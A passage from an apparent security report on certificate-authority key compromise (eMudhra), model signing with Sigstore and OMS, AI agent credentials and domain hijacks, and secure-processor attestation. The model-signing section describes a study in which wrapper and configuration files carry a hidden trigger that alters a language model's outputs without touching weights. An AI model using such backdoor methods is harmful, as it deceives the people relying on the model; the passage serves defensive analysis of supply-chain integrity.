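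Expiry is more dependable, because almost every program compares a certificate's dates with the clock. The CA/Browser Forum has agreed to cut the maximum lifetime of website certificates from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. This limits the damage when a thief steals a website's key or deceives a CA into issuing a certificate. It doesn't help against someone who has the CA's own key, because they can make a new certificate every day until the CA's intermediate certificate expires. eMudhra's intermediates were valid until April 2040, so a device that never receives an update could trust them for another 13 years. If they had been issued for three years, the same device would have rejected them from April 2028.

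### Did anyone use the keys?

The CT logs contain no certificates issued by the six website intermediates. Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari reject unlogged certificates, so we can safely conclude that nobody used the keys against people running up-to-date versions of these browsers with normal settings. CT succeeded more clearly here than in any of the other cases, because investigators didn't have to rely on eMudhra's records.

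Nobody knows whether false certificates were used against other software. DigiNotar's status server recorded hundreds of thousands of queries about the false certificate, but programs that don't check for revocation leave no such record. CT doesn't cover code signing, and India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, warned that attackers could have made malicious programs appear to come from a trusted publisher. The early concern was greatest for VPN users in countries whose governments intercept communications.

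eMudhra found no evidence of misuse, as Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* reported, and Srinivasan said that there had been no data breach. Both statements may be true, but they are weak evidence. An attacker could compute a key and forge certificates on a private computer without ever connecting to eMudhra's systems. There was also no theft to date, so investigators can't pick a day before which the keys were safe.

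### eMudhra leaves the web

eMudhra's first public statement (as eMudhra (2026) summarised it) described an incident involving a specific set of intermediates. Two days later, on 22 October, the company announced that it would leave the global business of website certificates. Srinivasan said that this brought in only 1% of its revenue and had become costly and complex, and blamed "social media amplification" for the scrutiny. India's technology ministry opened an investigation but also accused some social media accounts of fearmongering. By 30 October eMudhra had appointed the accounting firm KPMG as an outside reviewer, according to webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026). It had also promised the root programs a full report on the cause.

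eMudhra's other root in Chrome had not signed the weak keys, but the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* announced a cutoff of 16 November 2026 for certificates under that root, similar to the one for Entrust. Google had asked eMudhra how it generated and handled its keys, and the answers had not convinced Google that the danger was limited to the eight known weak keys. This standard is reasonable because testing can show that a key is weak, but outsiders have to trust the process that made the remaining keys to believe they are strong.

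In November, iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported that eight more eMudhra CAs had been revoked and that Microsoft had withdrawn its trust. Mozilla's *eMudhra*, the main bug report on the incident, was still open on 10 November. By then, Firefox users had reported that two Indian government websites, including a registration service, would no longer load. eMudhra had been one of very few Indian CAs that the major browsers accepted, so Indian organisations that want a domestic supplier now have even less choice.

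## Model signing with Sigstore: who vouches for a model file

Model signing lets a hospital check that the model it downloaded is the one the publisher released. NVIDIA, Google and IBM use the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format, from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. A publisher can use OMS with an ordinary key or with Sigstore, a free public service that runs its own certificate authority and logs. Sigstore borrows much of its design from the web, where a browser checks a website's certificate while it is still valid. A hospital, however, may check a model's signature years after the signer's certificate has expired.

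### From a folder of files to one signature

A model is usually a folder of files containing the weights (the numbers learned in training), configuration files, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature that covers all of these files.

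1. The publisher's software hashes every file. It can hash portions of a very large file separately to save time.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest with a fixed layout, so that the same list always produces the same bytes.
3. It signs the manifest and puts both into an envelope.
4. It adds whatever a recipient needs to identify the signer, such as a certificate, and saves the result as a separate file. The model's own files stay unchanged, so the format works for any kind of model.
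5. The hospital's software checks the signature and confirms that the hospital accepts this signer. It then hashes the files on its own disk and compares them with the manifest. A single mismatch is enough to reject the model.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends checking a model's files right after download and again just before loading, since someone could alter them in between. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that an ordinary processor can need several minutes to hash a 100-gigabyte model for each check. It proposes hashing on the graphics processor that will run the model, which is faster and leaves less opportunity to swap the files after the check.

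The manifest can also include claims about the model, such as what data it was trained on or how it scored on a test. The signature shows who made these claims, but not whether they are true.

### Three ways to identify the signer

Under OMS, the publisher chooses the key. The main options differ in what a thief has to steal and whether anyone could detect the theft.

| | Long-lived key | The organisation's own CA | Sigstore |
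| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What users must obtain safely | The publisher's public key | The organisation's root certificate | The signer's account name and login provider, and Sigstore's keys |
| What a thief needs | The private key | A signing key, or the CA's key | Access to the account |
| How long the theft is useful | Until users reject the key | Until the certificate expires or users reject it | Until the owner regains the account |
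| Public record of a forgery | None by default | None by default | Entries in Sigstore's logs |

NVIDIA uses its own certificate, which its *Model Signature Verification* tells users to download from the same online catalogue as the models and signatures. An attacker who controlled the catalogue could replace all three, and a new customer's check would still succeed. A customer who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate would notice the change.

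IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore. According to IBM's *Signature verification*, users should accept only signatures from the account Granite.Preview@ibm.com, with the account confirmed by IBM's login service. Users don't have to store a key for IBM, but they need to get the account name from a source they trust. IBM still describes the feature as experimental.

### How Sigstore turns a login into a signature

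Suppose an engineer at an AI laboratory signs a medical model with the account release@lab.example.

1. The engineer logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, which issues a signed token containing the account name.
2. The signing program creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token, records a precertificate in a public log and issues a certificate that links the key to the account. The certificate is valid for only a few minutes.
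4. The program signs the manifest and deletes the private key.
5. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a second public log, which records signatures. The program stores Rekor's proof of the entry with the signature.

The laboratory has no long-lived private key to steal, but it now depends on the login provider. Sigstore's *Threat Model* explains that a valid signature shows only that the signer logged in to the account at that time, whether or not they should have had access. An attacker who controls the provider can sign as any of its users. An attacker who controls Fulcio can sign as any user of any provider, much as DigiNotar's intruder could impersonate any website.

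### How five people protect the root

To check a signature, the hospital's software needs the public keys of Fulcio, Rekor and Fulcio's log. Sigstore distributes them through The Update Framework (TUF), a system of signed files for delivering software and keys safely.

The most important TUF file, the root file, lists who may sign the others. Sigstore's root has five key holders, and three of them must sign any change to the main keys. According to CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021), the organisers picked holders from different companies and regions, who would create their keys on hardware tokens during a live video stream. One of the five handed over to a successor in 2022. The holders keep their keys offline, so an intruder on Sigstore's servers can't use them.

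The same five people sign a second file that lists the keys of Fulcio and the logs. Two other files show which versions are current. An older copy of Sigstore's *root-signing*, with entries up to 2022, records that these two files expire after two weeks and that an automatic process renews them with keys held in Google's cloud. An attacker who stole only those online keys could keep users on an old list of keys but could not add a new key.

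If someone breaks into Fulcio, three root key holders can replace its key, and users' software will fetch the new list of trusted keys automatically, which is faster and more reliable than an update installed by hand. Sigstore can also keep working after losing two root keys. But an attacker with three could replace every key in the system, and Sigstore's administrators could not recover without regaining control of the root.

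### Who signs, and who checks

CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Google released the first stable version of the signing software in April 2025 with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer (Google, 2025). Google also built a prototype for Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* extends the format to packages of instructions and scripts for AI agents.

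OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) does not name Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, among the sites that have worked with the format. A publisher can still place a signature file beside a model there, because the format works without support from the site.

In the Kaggle prototype, the site signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle account. This makes signing almost effortless, but it also makes Kaggle both the distributor and the login provider. An intruder in Kaggle's login system could therefore sign an altered model in any uploader's name. CoSAI writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a compromised distributor altering a model, but that is true only if the publisher signs with an identity the distributor doesn't control.

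Checking signatures is much less common than signing models. NVIDIA's model-serving software automatically compares downloaded files with expected hashes, which catches damaged downloads, but customers must check the signature themselves. To do so, they have to find the model's exact version, download the model, signature and certificate, and run a separate command. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how models reach the servers that run them, found that enforcement at download was still manual in July 2026. It describes a tool, included in a Red Hat product, that checks the signature before a model starts, but only for workloads that an administrator has labelled for it.

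### Signed weights, unsigned behaviour

An OMS signature can cover a whole folder, but the publisher decides which files go in the folder. Besides the model, a chatbot needs wrapper code, which places the user's question in a template and formats the answer, and configuration files that control the wrapper. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) tested what an attacker can do by changing only the wrapper and its configuration files.

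The attack used a marker hidden in the wrapper and matching hashes in a configuration file. When both matched, the wrapper changed the model's answer after it was produced, for example by adding text at the beginning. The attack was tested on fifteen language and vision models without changing any weights. Signing only the weights did not stop it, because the signed files were unchanged. Signing the wrapper and configuration together with the weights did.

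The demonstration is somewhat artificial because the trigger needs a secret key that someone has to supply on the machine running the model. An attacker could drop the key and use a simpler trigger, which would be easier to find, but the signature still wouldn't cover it. A publisher can close this gap by signing everything that affects the output, though this won't help against a dishonest publisher.

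Many people run models on their own computers in a quantized form, which stores each weight with fewer bits, often four, to save memory. Quantizing changes the file and therefore its hash, so the original signature no longer applies. The person who made the quantized copy can sign it, but that signature doesn't show that the copy is faithful to the original. To check that, someone has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same bytes.

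*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of converted models on Hugging Face. None of the 198 that contained suitable files recorded enough information to repeat the conversion. The usual file format has no field for the compiler and processor settings, which can cause small rounding differences that change the stored weights.

Some of these files can still be reproduced. Liu and Tsai took four collections that disclosed most of their inputs and supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model. They then reproduced seven of eight files on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested and increased the model's prediction error by only 0.06%. Making this setting the default in the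 conversion software could make independent checks much easier.

### A stolen publisher account

Suppose a thief takes over the account release@lab.example on 1 May. On 3 May the thief signs an altered version of the medical model and uploads it in the laboratory's name. The hospital downloads it, and every check succeeds because the account is on the hospital's list of accepted signers, Fulcio's certificate is genuine, and the signature is in Rekor.

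The log now shows that someone signed a file as release@lab.example on 3 May. The entry contains a hash of what they signed, the signature and the certificate, but not the model, so a stranger reading it has no reason to suspect anything, but the laboratory does because it released nothing that day. The thief might delete other traces, such as build records, but can't remove the log entry without breaking the Merkle tree's consistency.

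This helps only if the laboratory monitors the log. Sigstore provides rekor-monitor, a program that searches new entries for a chosen account. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes the security company's work to make rekor-monitor ready for general use, and suggests a hosted service that would alert anyone who signed up. In its first-quarter report, Sigstore (2026) wrote that such a website was under construction. A laboratory that had not set up its own monitor could easily miss the entry. If the thief had instead stolen a long-lived key, there might be no entry to find.

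Suppose the laboratory notices on 10 May and then regains the account. This stops new forgeries but does nothing about the altered model. Sigstore's threat model leaves stolen accounts to the login provider, and TUF withdraws the keys of Sigstore's services, not publishers' accounts. The hospital's software also receives nothing like Chrome's list of blocked certificates. The laboratory therefore has to publish a warning, ask the sharing site to remove the file, and contact any customers it knows about.

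For container software, Fotiou and colleagues recommend removing the stolen identity from the list of accepted signers, blocking the hash of each malicious file, isolating or replacing copies already in use, and issuing newly signed versions. The same steps suit models, but removing the stolen identity would also cause the laboratory's earlier, genuine models to be rejected. The hospital could avoid this by keeping a list of the hashes it had accepted before the theft.

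The signature on the hospital's downloaded copy remains valid, so checking it again before each use won't reveal the problem. The hospital has to learn the altered file's hash and know which machines hold that file. If someone has quantized or retrained the altered model, the result has a different hash, so blocking the original hash won't stop it. CoSAI encourages publishers of derived models to include signed links to the models they started from, which would let the hospital trace these copies if their makers had added the links.

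### Signatures that outlive their certificates

Fulcio's certificates expire within minutes, but a hospital may use a model for years. Sigstore therefore checks whether the certificate was valid when the engineer signed the model, even if it has since expired. If the certificate was valid from 12:00 to 12:10 and reliable evidence shows that the signature existed at 12:03, the hospital can accept the signature years later. Without such evidence, someone who had copied the temporary private key before its deletion could sign a file the following year and claim that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

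The evidence used to come from Rekor's own clock. Sigstore's *Timestamps* acknowledges as a weakness that the first version of Rekor keeps the time outside the Merkle tree. Whoever runs the log, or breaks into it, can change the time undetected.

Rekor's second version, which Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced in October 2025, no longer supplies the signing time. The signing program instead gets a timestamp from a separate timestamp authority, which signs the current time together with a hash of the signature. The timestamp should cover the signature because a timestamp on the model would show that the model existed but not that anyone had signed it. Any organisation can run a timestamp authority, so a thief who controls Rekor can no longer backdate a signature without outside help. In early 2026, Sigstore expected to make the new version the default within months.

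The hospital's software also has to check the time correctly, and in 2026 developers fixed several Sigstore programs that did not. OSV's *CVE-2026-48816* (2026), an entry in a public database of security flaws, describes a JavaScript version that relied on a time the log's proof did not authenticate. OSV's *CVE-2026-48791* describes a Java version that had stopped comparing the log's time with the certificate. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026) describes a Go program that could accept new signatures made with an expired long-lived key. Each flaw affected only certain versions or uses, but such mistakes are easy to miss because genuine signatures still pass.

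If a reliable timestamp shows that the laboratory signed a model in April, before the theft on 1 May, the hospital can keep using that model. Timestamps are especially useful with a long-lived key, because without them a thief could put any date on a new signature.

Signatures from 1 to 10 May are harder to judge, because both the thief and the laboratory's engineers could use the account then, and an accurate timestamp doesn't show who signed. The laboratory can compare each hash with its own release records, as long as the thief couldn't alter those too. The date the compromise began may also be wrong, so it is safer to choose an early cutoff and re-sign the genuine models signed after it. The same problem arises when TUF is used to withdraw one of Sigstore's own keys. TUF keeps older signatures valid by recording when the compromise began, and that date is also an estimate.

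### Would a false model signature come to light?

Certificate Transparency (CT) works for the web because certificates are public, site owners can recognise false ones, and browsers reject certificates without evidence of logging. Model signing only partly meets these conditions.

Anyone can read Sigstore's logs, and OpenSSF offers a copy of Rekor's records for researchers. But the public service relies on one operator for Rekor, whereas Chrome requires evidence from logs run by at least two operators. A single operator could show different users different versions of the log, known as a split view. Sigstore plans to add witnesses to the second version of Rekor, which would make that much harder. Signatures made with a publisher's own key or certificate may not be in any public log, and NVIDIA's instructions don't include a step for customers to check for an entry.

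A laboratory that releases a few models a year should easily recognise a log entry it didn't make, but most people who upload a model to a site like Kaggle will never check the log. Even a diligent reader can't tell from the log whether the person who signed a quantized copy converted the original faithfully.

The biggest weakness is that most software will load an unsigned model. Sigstore's checks require a log entry, but they run only if the hospital has set them up and made them compulsory. A thief can target users who haven't done this by uploading the altered model without a signature file, and doesn't need to steal the laboratory's account or appear in any log.

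## Agent identity: stolen token keys and hijacked domains

An AI agent that shops or makes bookings for someone has to show each website whose agent it is and what it may do. As of late 2026, agents have four main kinds of credential for this: signatures on web requests, tokens from a login provider, certificates for individual programs, and signed descriptions that agents exchange. Two attacks show how these credentials could fail. In 2023, spies used one stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens and read the email of US officials. In September 2026, attackers broke into the domain systems of three countries and territories and obtained valid certificates for Google's sites. Neither attack targeted AI agents, but agents' credentials depend on the same kinds of keys and domains.

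### Signing each web request

Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by a name in the request, which anyone can copy, or by internet address, which cloud customers share or use one after another. Web Bot Auth instead has these visitors sign their requests, as described in the standard's current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026).

1. The company creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory, a file at a fixed address on shopper.example.
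2. The agent signs each request. The signature covers at least the name of the website it is visiting, the location of the directory, and a start and end time.
3. The website downloads the directory over an ordinary encrypted connection and uses the key to check the signature. It stores the key for later requests.
4. The website applies its own policy, for example by admitting the agent, slowing it down or blocking it.

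The agent's identity is the directory's address, so the company can change keys without losing its reputation with websites. The website trusts a key because of the encrypted connection in step 3, so the trust roots are the CAs that the website's software accepts. The website also depends on the organisation that runs the domain registry, because anyone who controls a domain's records can get a certificate for it.

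A valid signature shows only that someone with a key from that directory signed the request, not who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) therefore announces continuing checks on whether recognised bots follow websites' crawling rules and slow down when a site asks them to.

An eavesdropper could also resend a signed request. A signature that covers only the website's name works for any page on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for repeated requests, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*.

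The IETF's working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, after companies had been using the protocol for more than a year. Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and agents from OpenAI and Amazon sign their requests. Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes for agents on the same protocol. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls the feature experimental and advises websites to keep the older checks as their default.

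A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), proposes a common format for describing and listing signing agents. If many websites relied on one such list, its maintainer would have some of the power over agents that browser makers have over CAs.

### Tokens, program certificates and agent cards

When a traveller's agent presents a login token to a railway, the railway trusts the identity provider's signing key. It normally downloads the matching public key from the provider's website, so it also relies on the provider's domain and on a CA. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A provider can instead tie a token to a key that the agent must prove it has, so a copied token is useless on its own.

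**Workload certificates** identify programs inside an organisation. SPIFFE, an open standard for them, gives each program a name such as spiffe://railway.example/booking-agent. In SPIRE, the best-known software for SPIFFE, a helper on each machine checks details of the running program, including its user account or container. If the details match an entry registered by an administrator, SPIRE issues a certificate that identifies the program but not the person it is working for. The certificate lasts one hour by default, and SPIRE renews it automatically. The trust root is the organisation's own CA. Two organisations can recognise each other's programs by exchanging root keys.

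Agents that work together can publish signed descriptions of themselves. In Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, an agent card lists an agent's skills, address and accepted login methods. Signing the card is optional. Another agent can check the signature with a key it already has or one it downloads from an address given in the signature. An agent that downloads keys from any address it is given learns only that the card's author controls some website.

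| Credential | Who signs | What the checker ultimately trusts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed web request | The agent's operator | The operator's domain and the CAs on the checker's list |
| Login token | The identity provider | The provider's signing key, usually fetched from its domain |
| SPIFFE certificate | The organisation's internal CA | That CA's root key |
| Signed agent card | The agent's publisher | A stored key, or the domain that supplies the key |

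NIST, the American standards agency, is mostly trying to apply existing standards to agents. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre proposed a demonstration project on agent identity and authorisation, with SPIFFE and the OAuth token standards among the candidate standards. NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had released draft guidance in December 2025 on protecting tokens from forgery and theft. The 2023 Microsoft break-in shows why such guidance is needed.

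### Storm-0558: one key, hundreds of mailboxes

In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China began reading email in Microsoft's cloud. It reached the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including those of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US government and industry experts, examined the case in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

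The intruders had a private key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. They could use it to create a token for any user without that person's password. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in 2021. But Microsoft replaced these keys by hand, and it stopped that year after the process contributed to a major outage. No alarm warned staff that an old key was still active.

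A consumer key should not have given access to government mailboxes, but in 2018 Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys through a common service. The email system checked that a published key had signed each token, but not that the key was allowed to sign for business accounts. Its developers had wrongly assumed that a shared software library checked this permission.

Meunier and Major warn of a similar mistake in Web Bot Auth. Suppose a website stores every agent's keys in one list and looks them up by key alone. An attacker could publish a key under evil.example, sign a request with it and claim to be shopper.example. The signature would be valid, and the website would attribute the request to the wrong agent. Shopper.example couldn't stop this by changing its keys, because the website wouldn't check shopper.example's directory. The draft therefore requires websites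 to look up each key together with the address it came from.

The US State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the break-in, when it noticed in mid-June that an unfamiliar application was reading its email. The department had written its own alert, based on a log that recorded access to individual messages. It had the log only because it paid for a premium licence. Microsoft later made the log available to more customers at no extra cost.

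Microsoft first investigated whether the intruders had stolen genuine credentials. It blocked the forged tokens in its webmail service on 27 June, about six weeks after the intrusion began, and finished replacing the key two days later. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and needed to overhaul its security culture. It also found that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft had published a theory involving a file saved after a software crash, but it had never found a crash file containing the key. It didn't correct its account until March 2024.

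An identity provider that signs tokens for millions of agents would face the same danger. A thief with its key could forge a token that let a fake agent spend any traveller's money, and the provider would have no record of it. The railway could find the fraudulent purchase in its own logs, but it would need a reason to look. The State Department's alert worked because staff knew which applications normally read their email. Agents often work around the clock and use unfamiliar combinations of services, so unusual activity is harder to recognise.

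The board described a better defence at Google. After an intrusion in 2009, Google rebuilt its login system to rely, as far as possible, on tokens that it records in a database when it issues them. It can then reject a token it never issued, even if the signature is valid. DigiNotar made a similar change when it configured its status server to reject unknown serial numbers. With this design, a thief needs access to the database as well as the key. But somebody has to check the database each time an agent uses a token, and if outside websites do so, the provider learns which sites each person's agent visits.

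### Three hijacked domain registries

A domain registry keeps the records used to locate every domain under its ending. In September 2026, attackers compromised the systems behind .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) explains that the attackers changed DNS records and obtained certificates for several Google domains and for other organisations. They did not break into Google's systems.

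A CA typically checks an application by asking the applicant to put a random value in the domain's DNS records. The attackers controlled those records, so they could pass the test. Google has no reason to believe the CAs did anything wrong.

CAs now repeat such checks from several places on the internet. Google describes this as an effective defence against attackers who divert network traffic, because the diversion may not affect every place. Repeating the checks doesn't help when the registry sends everyone to the attacker's servers, since every check then gets the same false answer.

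Google advises domain owners to publish restrictive CAA records, which list the CAs allowed to issue certificates for a domain. CAA helps against an attacker who has broken into a web server but can't change the domain's DNS. In a registry hijack, the attacker can usually remove or replace the CAA record. DNSSEC, which signs DNS records, has the same limit because the registry also publishes the fingerprint of each domain's signing key. Both measures are worth having, but they probably wouldn't have stopped this attack.

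The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) found 12 of the certificates by searching public CT logs for a small set of Google and YouTube names. Let's Encrypt had issued 11 of them and ZeroSSL one. The logs give these times:

| Domain ending | Certificates found | First logged | Time from logging to revocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .gh | 2 | 22 September | About 3.6 days |
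| .sl | 6 | 25 September | 34 hours for one, about 6.6 days for the other five |
| .as | 4 | 27 September | About 4.6 days |

Revocation was uneven. Certificates for google.com.sl from ZeroSSL and Let's Encrypt entered the logs in the same minute. ZeroSSL revoked its certificate on 26 September, but the Let's Encrypt one remained valid for five more days. Anyone who searched the logs for google.com.sl on 26 September could have found both. Let's Encrypt also revoked the two .gh certificates that day, a day before the attackers obtained the .as ones.

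Google wrote on 6 October that it had learned of the hijacks the previous week, which was at least five days after the first certificate appeared in the logs. Few companies are better equipped to watch CT, so others may take even longer to notice. The attackers' choice of domains may partly explain the delay. Domain Brief's *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains* notes that Google advises also monitoring parked country domains, which owners hold but don't actively use.

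CT was still very useful once people started looking. Google used it to find certificates for other well-known brands and blocked those certificates in Chrome. iTnews counted 32 false certificates by comparing the logs with Chrome's blocklist, though CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* notes that nobody has independently reproduced that figure. *Certificati veri per domini falsi* (Fadda, 2026) reports that Google could not guarantee it had found every victim.

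### What a stolen domain would do to an agent

Suppose attackers hijack shopper.example for one afternoon. They don't need the company's private key, because they can obtain a certificate and publish a directory with their own key. They then send signed requests to a shop, which downloads the directory over a valid encrypted connection and accepts the false agent as the real one.

The genuine agent may also lose access. Under Meunier and Major's rules, a newer directory replaces an older one, even if it leaves out a key the older one contained. This normally lets the company remove a stolen key, but during a hijack the attackers can use it to remove the genuine key from any website that refreshes its copy of the directory.

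Recovering the domain doesn't immediately end the attack. The draft has no system for revoking keys, so the shop may keep accepting the attackers' key until its stored copy expires. The attackers may have influenced the expiry date, because a directory comes with a suggested storage time. Revoking the false web certificate doesn't help either, because the shop has already downloaded the directory. The shop would have to discard the stored key or have already set a short limit on how long it keeps any directory.

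Many websites leave these checks to a service such as Cloudflare. If that service stored a false directory, it could admit the attackers to every site it protects. It could also correct the mistake for all of them at once, whereas thousands of websites running their own checks would each have to learn of the problem.

Hijacking an identity provider's domain could do even more harm. Websites download the provider's public keys from that domain, so attackers could substitute their own keys and then sign tokens for any user. They would have much the same power as Storm-0558 had, without stealing a key. Websites that had recently stored the genuine keys would be safe until they next refreshed them. SPIFFE certificates used within one organisation are less exposed, because the organisation distributes its root through its own systems.

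Choosing a domain ending is therefore a security decision. Google's agent identifies itself as agent.bot.goog, and Google runs the .goog registry. Many AI companies use .ai, Anguilla's country code. The .ai registry may be well run, but these companies rely on it without controlling it.

A website could protect itself by accepting a new key only if the agent's old key had signed it. Hijackers without the old key would then fail, even with full control of the domain. But an operator that lost its key couldn't introduce a replacement, so it would need another way to prove its identity, such as a backup key kept offline.

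### Acting for a user, and for another agent

An agent usually acts on someone else's authority, and it may pass part of its task to another agent. Suppose a traveller asks a travel agent to arrange a trip, and the travel agent asks a hotel agent to book a room. The hotel needs to know that the traveller authorised the booking and that neither agent has exceeded its instructions.

OAuth's token exchange standard, RFC 8693, covers part of this. The travel agent gives the provider its token and gets a new one for the hotel agent. The new token can be limited to one hotel and a maximum price. It names the traveller and the hotel agent, and can list earlier agents in the chain. However, under the standard, the hotel must not consider those earlier agents when deciding whether to allow access. If an attacker has taken over the travel agent, the hotel therefore can't rely on the standard's rules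 to reject the booking, so the provider has to block it when the travel agent requests the new token.

Web Bot Auth doesn't address delegation. A request can carry signatures from two agents, and the second agent's signature can cover the first's, but this proves only that the second agent saw the first signature, not that the first agent agreed to anything.

Revocation has to reach every agent in the chain. Suppose the traveller cancels the trip at 15:00, but the travel agent's token doesn't expire until 15:05. At 15:04 the travel agent exchanges its token for one that the hotel agent can use for an hour. If the provider doesn't check whether the traveller's permission is still valid, the hotel agent can keep booking until 16:04. The provider can prevent this by checking the original permission at every exchange. It can also refuse to let a new token outlast the one it came from, so the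 hotel agent would have to stop at 15:05.

Short-lived credentials help when revocation fails, both on the web and for agents. A stolen bearer token that lasts five minutes soon becomes useless. But a provider that issues such tokens must always be available, since even a brief outage would stop every agent that depends on it. Short lifetimes also can't undo a purchase made with a stolen token or stop a thief who has the provider's signing key. Keeping an agent's key in attested hardware would make it harder to copy, but would also require trusting the chip maker's keys.

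Websites also want to know more about the people behind agents. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) introduces a coalition on trusted delegation that plans to bring proposals to standards bodies. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports Cloudflare's view that users should remain accountable to websites when an agent acts for them. Cloudflare already offers its customers a hashed user ID that lets a shop block one abusive user without blocking everyone who uses the same agent. Rijo adds that Cloudflare has not named the coalition's members.

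This accountability can conflict with privacy. Meunier and Major advise against tying a signing key to a particular person, because websites could use the key to track that person. A user ID that is the same on every site has the same problem. If each site received a different ID for the same person, a shop could still block a customer, but two shops could not use the IDs to discover that they had a customer in common.

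### Could public logs expose a false agent?

Agent keys come fairly close to meeting two of the three conditions that make public logs useful for web certificates. Web Bot Auth directories are already public, and a company can recognise a false key because it knows which ones it published. But a directory lists only the current keys, so after a hijack the company may not be able to find out which keys the attackers published unless a website kept a copy.

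A log of directory changes could fill this gap. It would be small, because companies change keys far less often than agents send requests, and it would contain little personal information if the keys belonged to companies. Until one exists, agent operators can watch CT logs for unexpected certificates for their domains. This only catches an attacker whose certificate has been logged, and the server software that downloads directories often doesn't require that.

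Tokens are much harder to log publicly. A single entry could reveal that someone's agent had contacted a cancer clinic or a divorce lawyer, and when. Hashing the person's email address would give little protection, because anyone could hash a list of known addresses and look for matches. Even without a name, an entry's time and destination might identify someone.

A provider could instead publish only the root hash of a Merkle tree of its tokens, with a random value mixed into each entry so that outsiders can't guess the contents. Each agent would present an inclusion proof with its token, and users could privately see the entries made in their names. A thief with only the signing key then couldn't produce an acceptable token. But agents would have to wait for the tree to update before using a new token, and users would have to check their entries. For most services, a private record that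 the provider checks and the user can read is probably more practical.

SPIFFE certificates need no public log if only one organisation relies on them. Its security team can compare the certificates with the programs the organisation meant to run, as long as the internal CA's administrators can't alter the records. Agent cards are easier to publish, because their owners want people to find them.

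Browsers refuse unlogged certificates, but websites are unlikely to refuse every unsigned request, since most web requests have no signature. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is not evidence about the sender and gives a website no reason to treat the request differently. An attacker can therefore leave out the signature and visit as an anonymous user. A shop could still demand a logged key for specific actions, such as payments by agents. To take those actions, an attacker would have to log the false key, where the real company could see it.

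## Compute attestation: keys extracted from secure processors

A customer who checks a quote from a processor with a trusted execution environment (TEE) has no other way to inspect the machine, so the quote is trustworthy only if the signing key stays inside the chip. In October 2025 researchers announced that they had used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract such keys from Intel servers that passed Intel's own checks as fully up to date. With those keys they could produce valid quotes for computers that had no TEE protection.

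### From the chip's secret to the customer's check

Suppose the law firm in the earlier example sends its documents to a model that runs on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the model's arithmetic. The Intel part of the evidence works like this:

1. At the factory, Intel writes a secret number into the processor's fuses, which nobody can rewrite.
2. The processor combines this secret with its firmware version to derive a private key, the provisioning certification key. Intel issues a certificate for the matching public key.
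3. Intel's software on the machine creates an attestation key and uses the provisioning key to sign it.
4. When the firm asks for a quote, Intel's software signs it with the attestation key and includes the firmware version.
5. The firm's verifier follows the signatures up to Intel's root key. It also downloads Intel's list of revoked chips and a signed table that gives each firmware version a status. The best status is "UpToDate".
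6. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values.

Intel can't supply the reference values for the virtual machine, because they depend on what the cloud company and the model's owner loaded. Whoever built the machine's software has to publish them, preferably with source code from which anyone can reproduce the same hashes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that Google signs the firmware measurements for its protected machines but publishes neither the source code nor a reproducible build. A customer can therefore confirm that the firmware is Google's but can't easily find out what it does.

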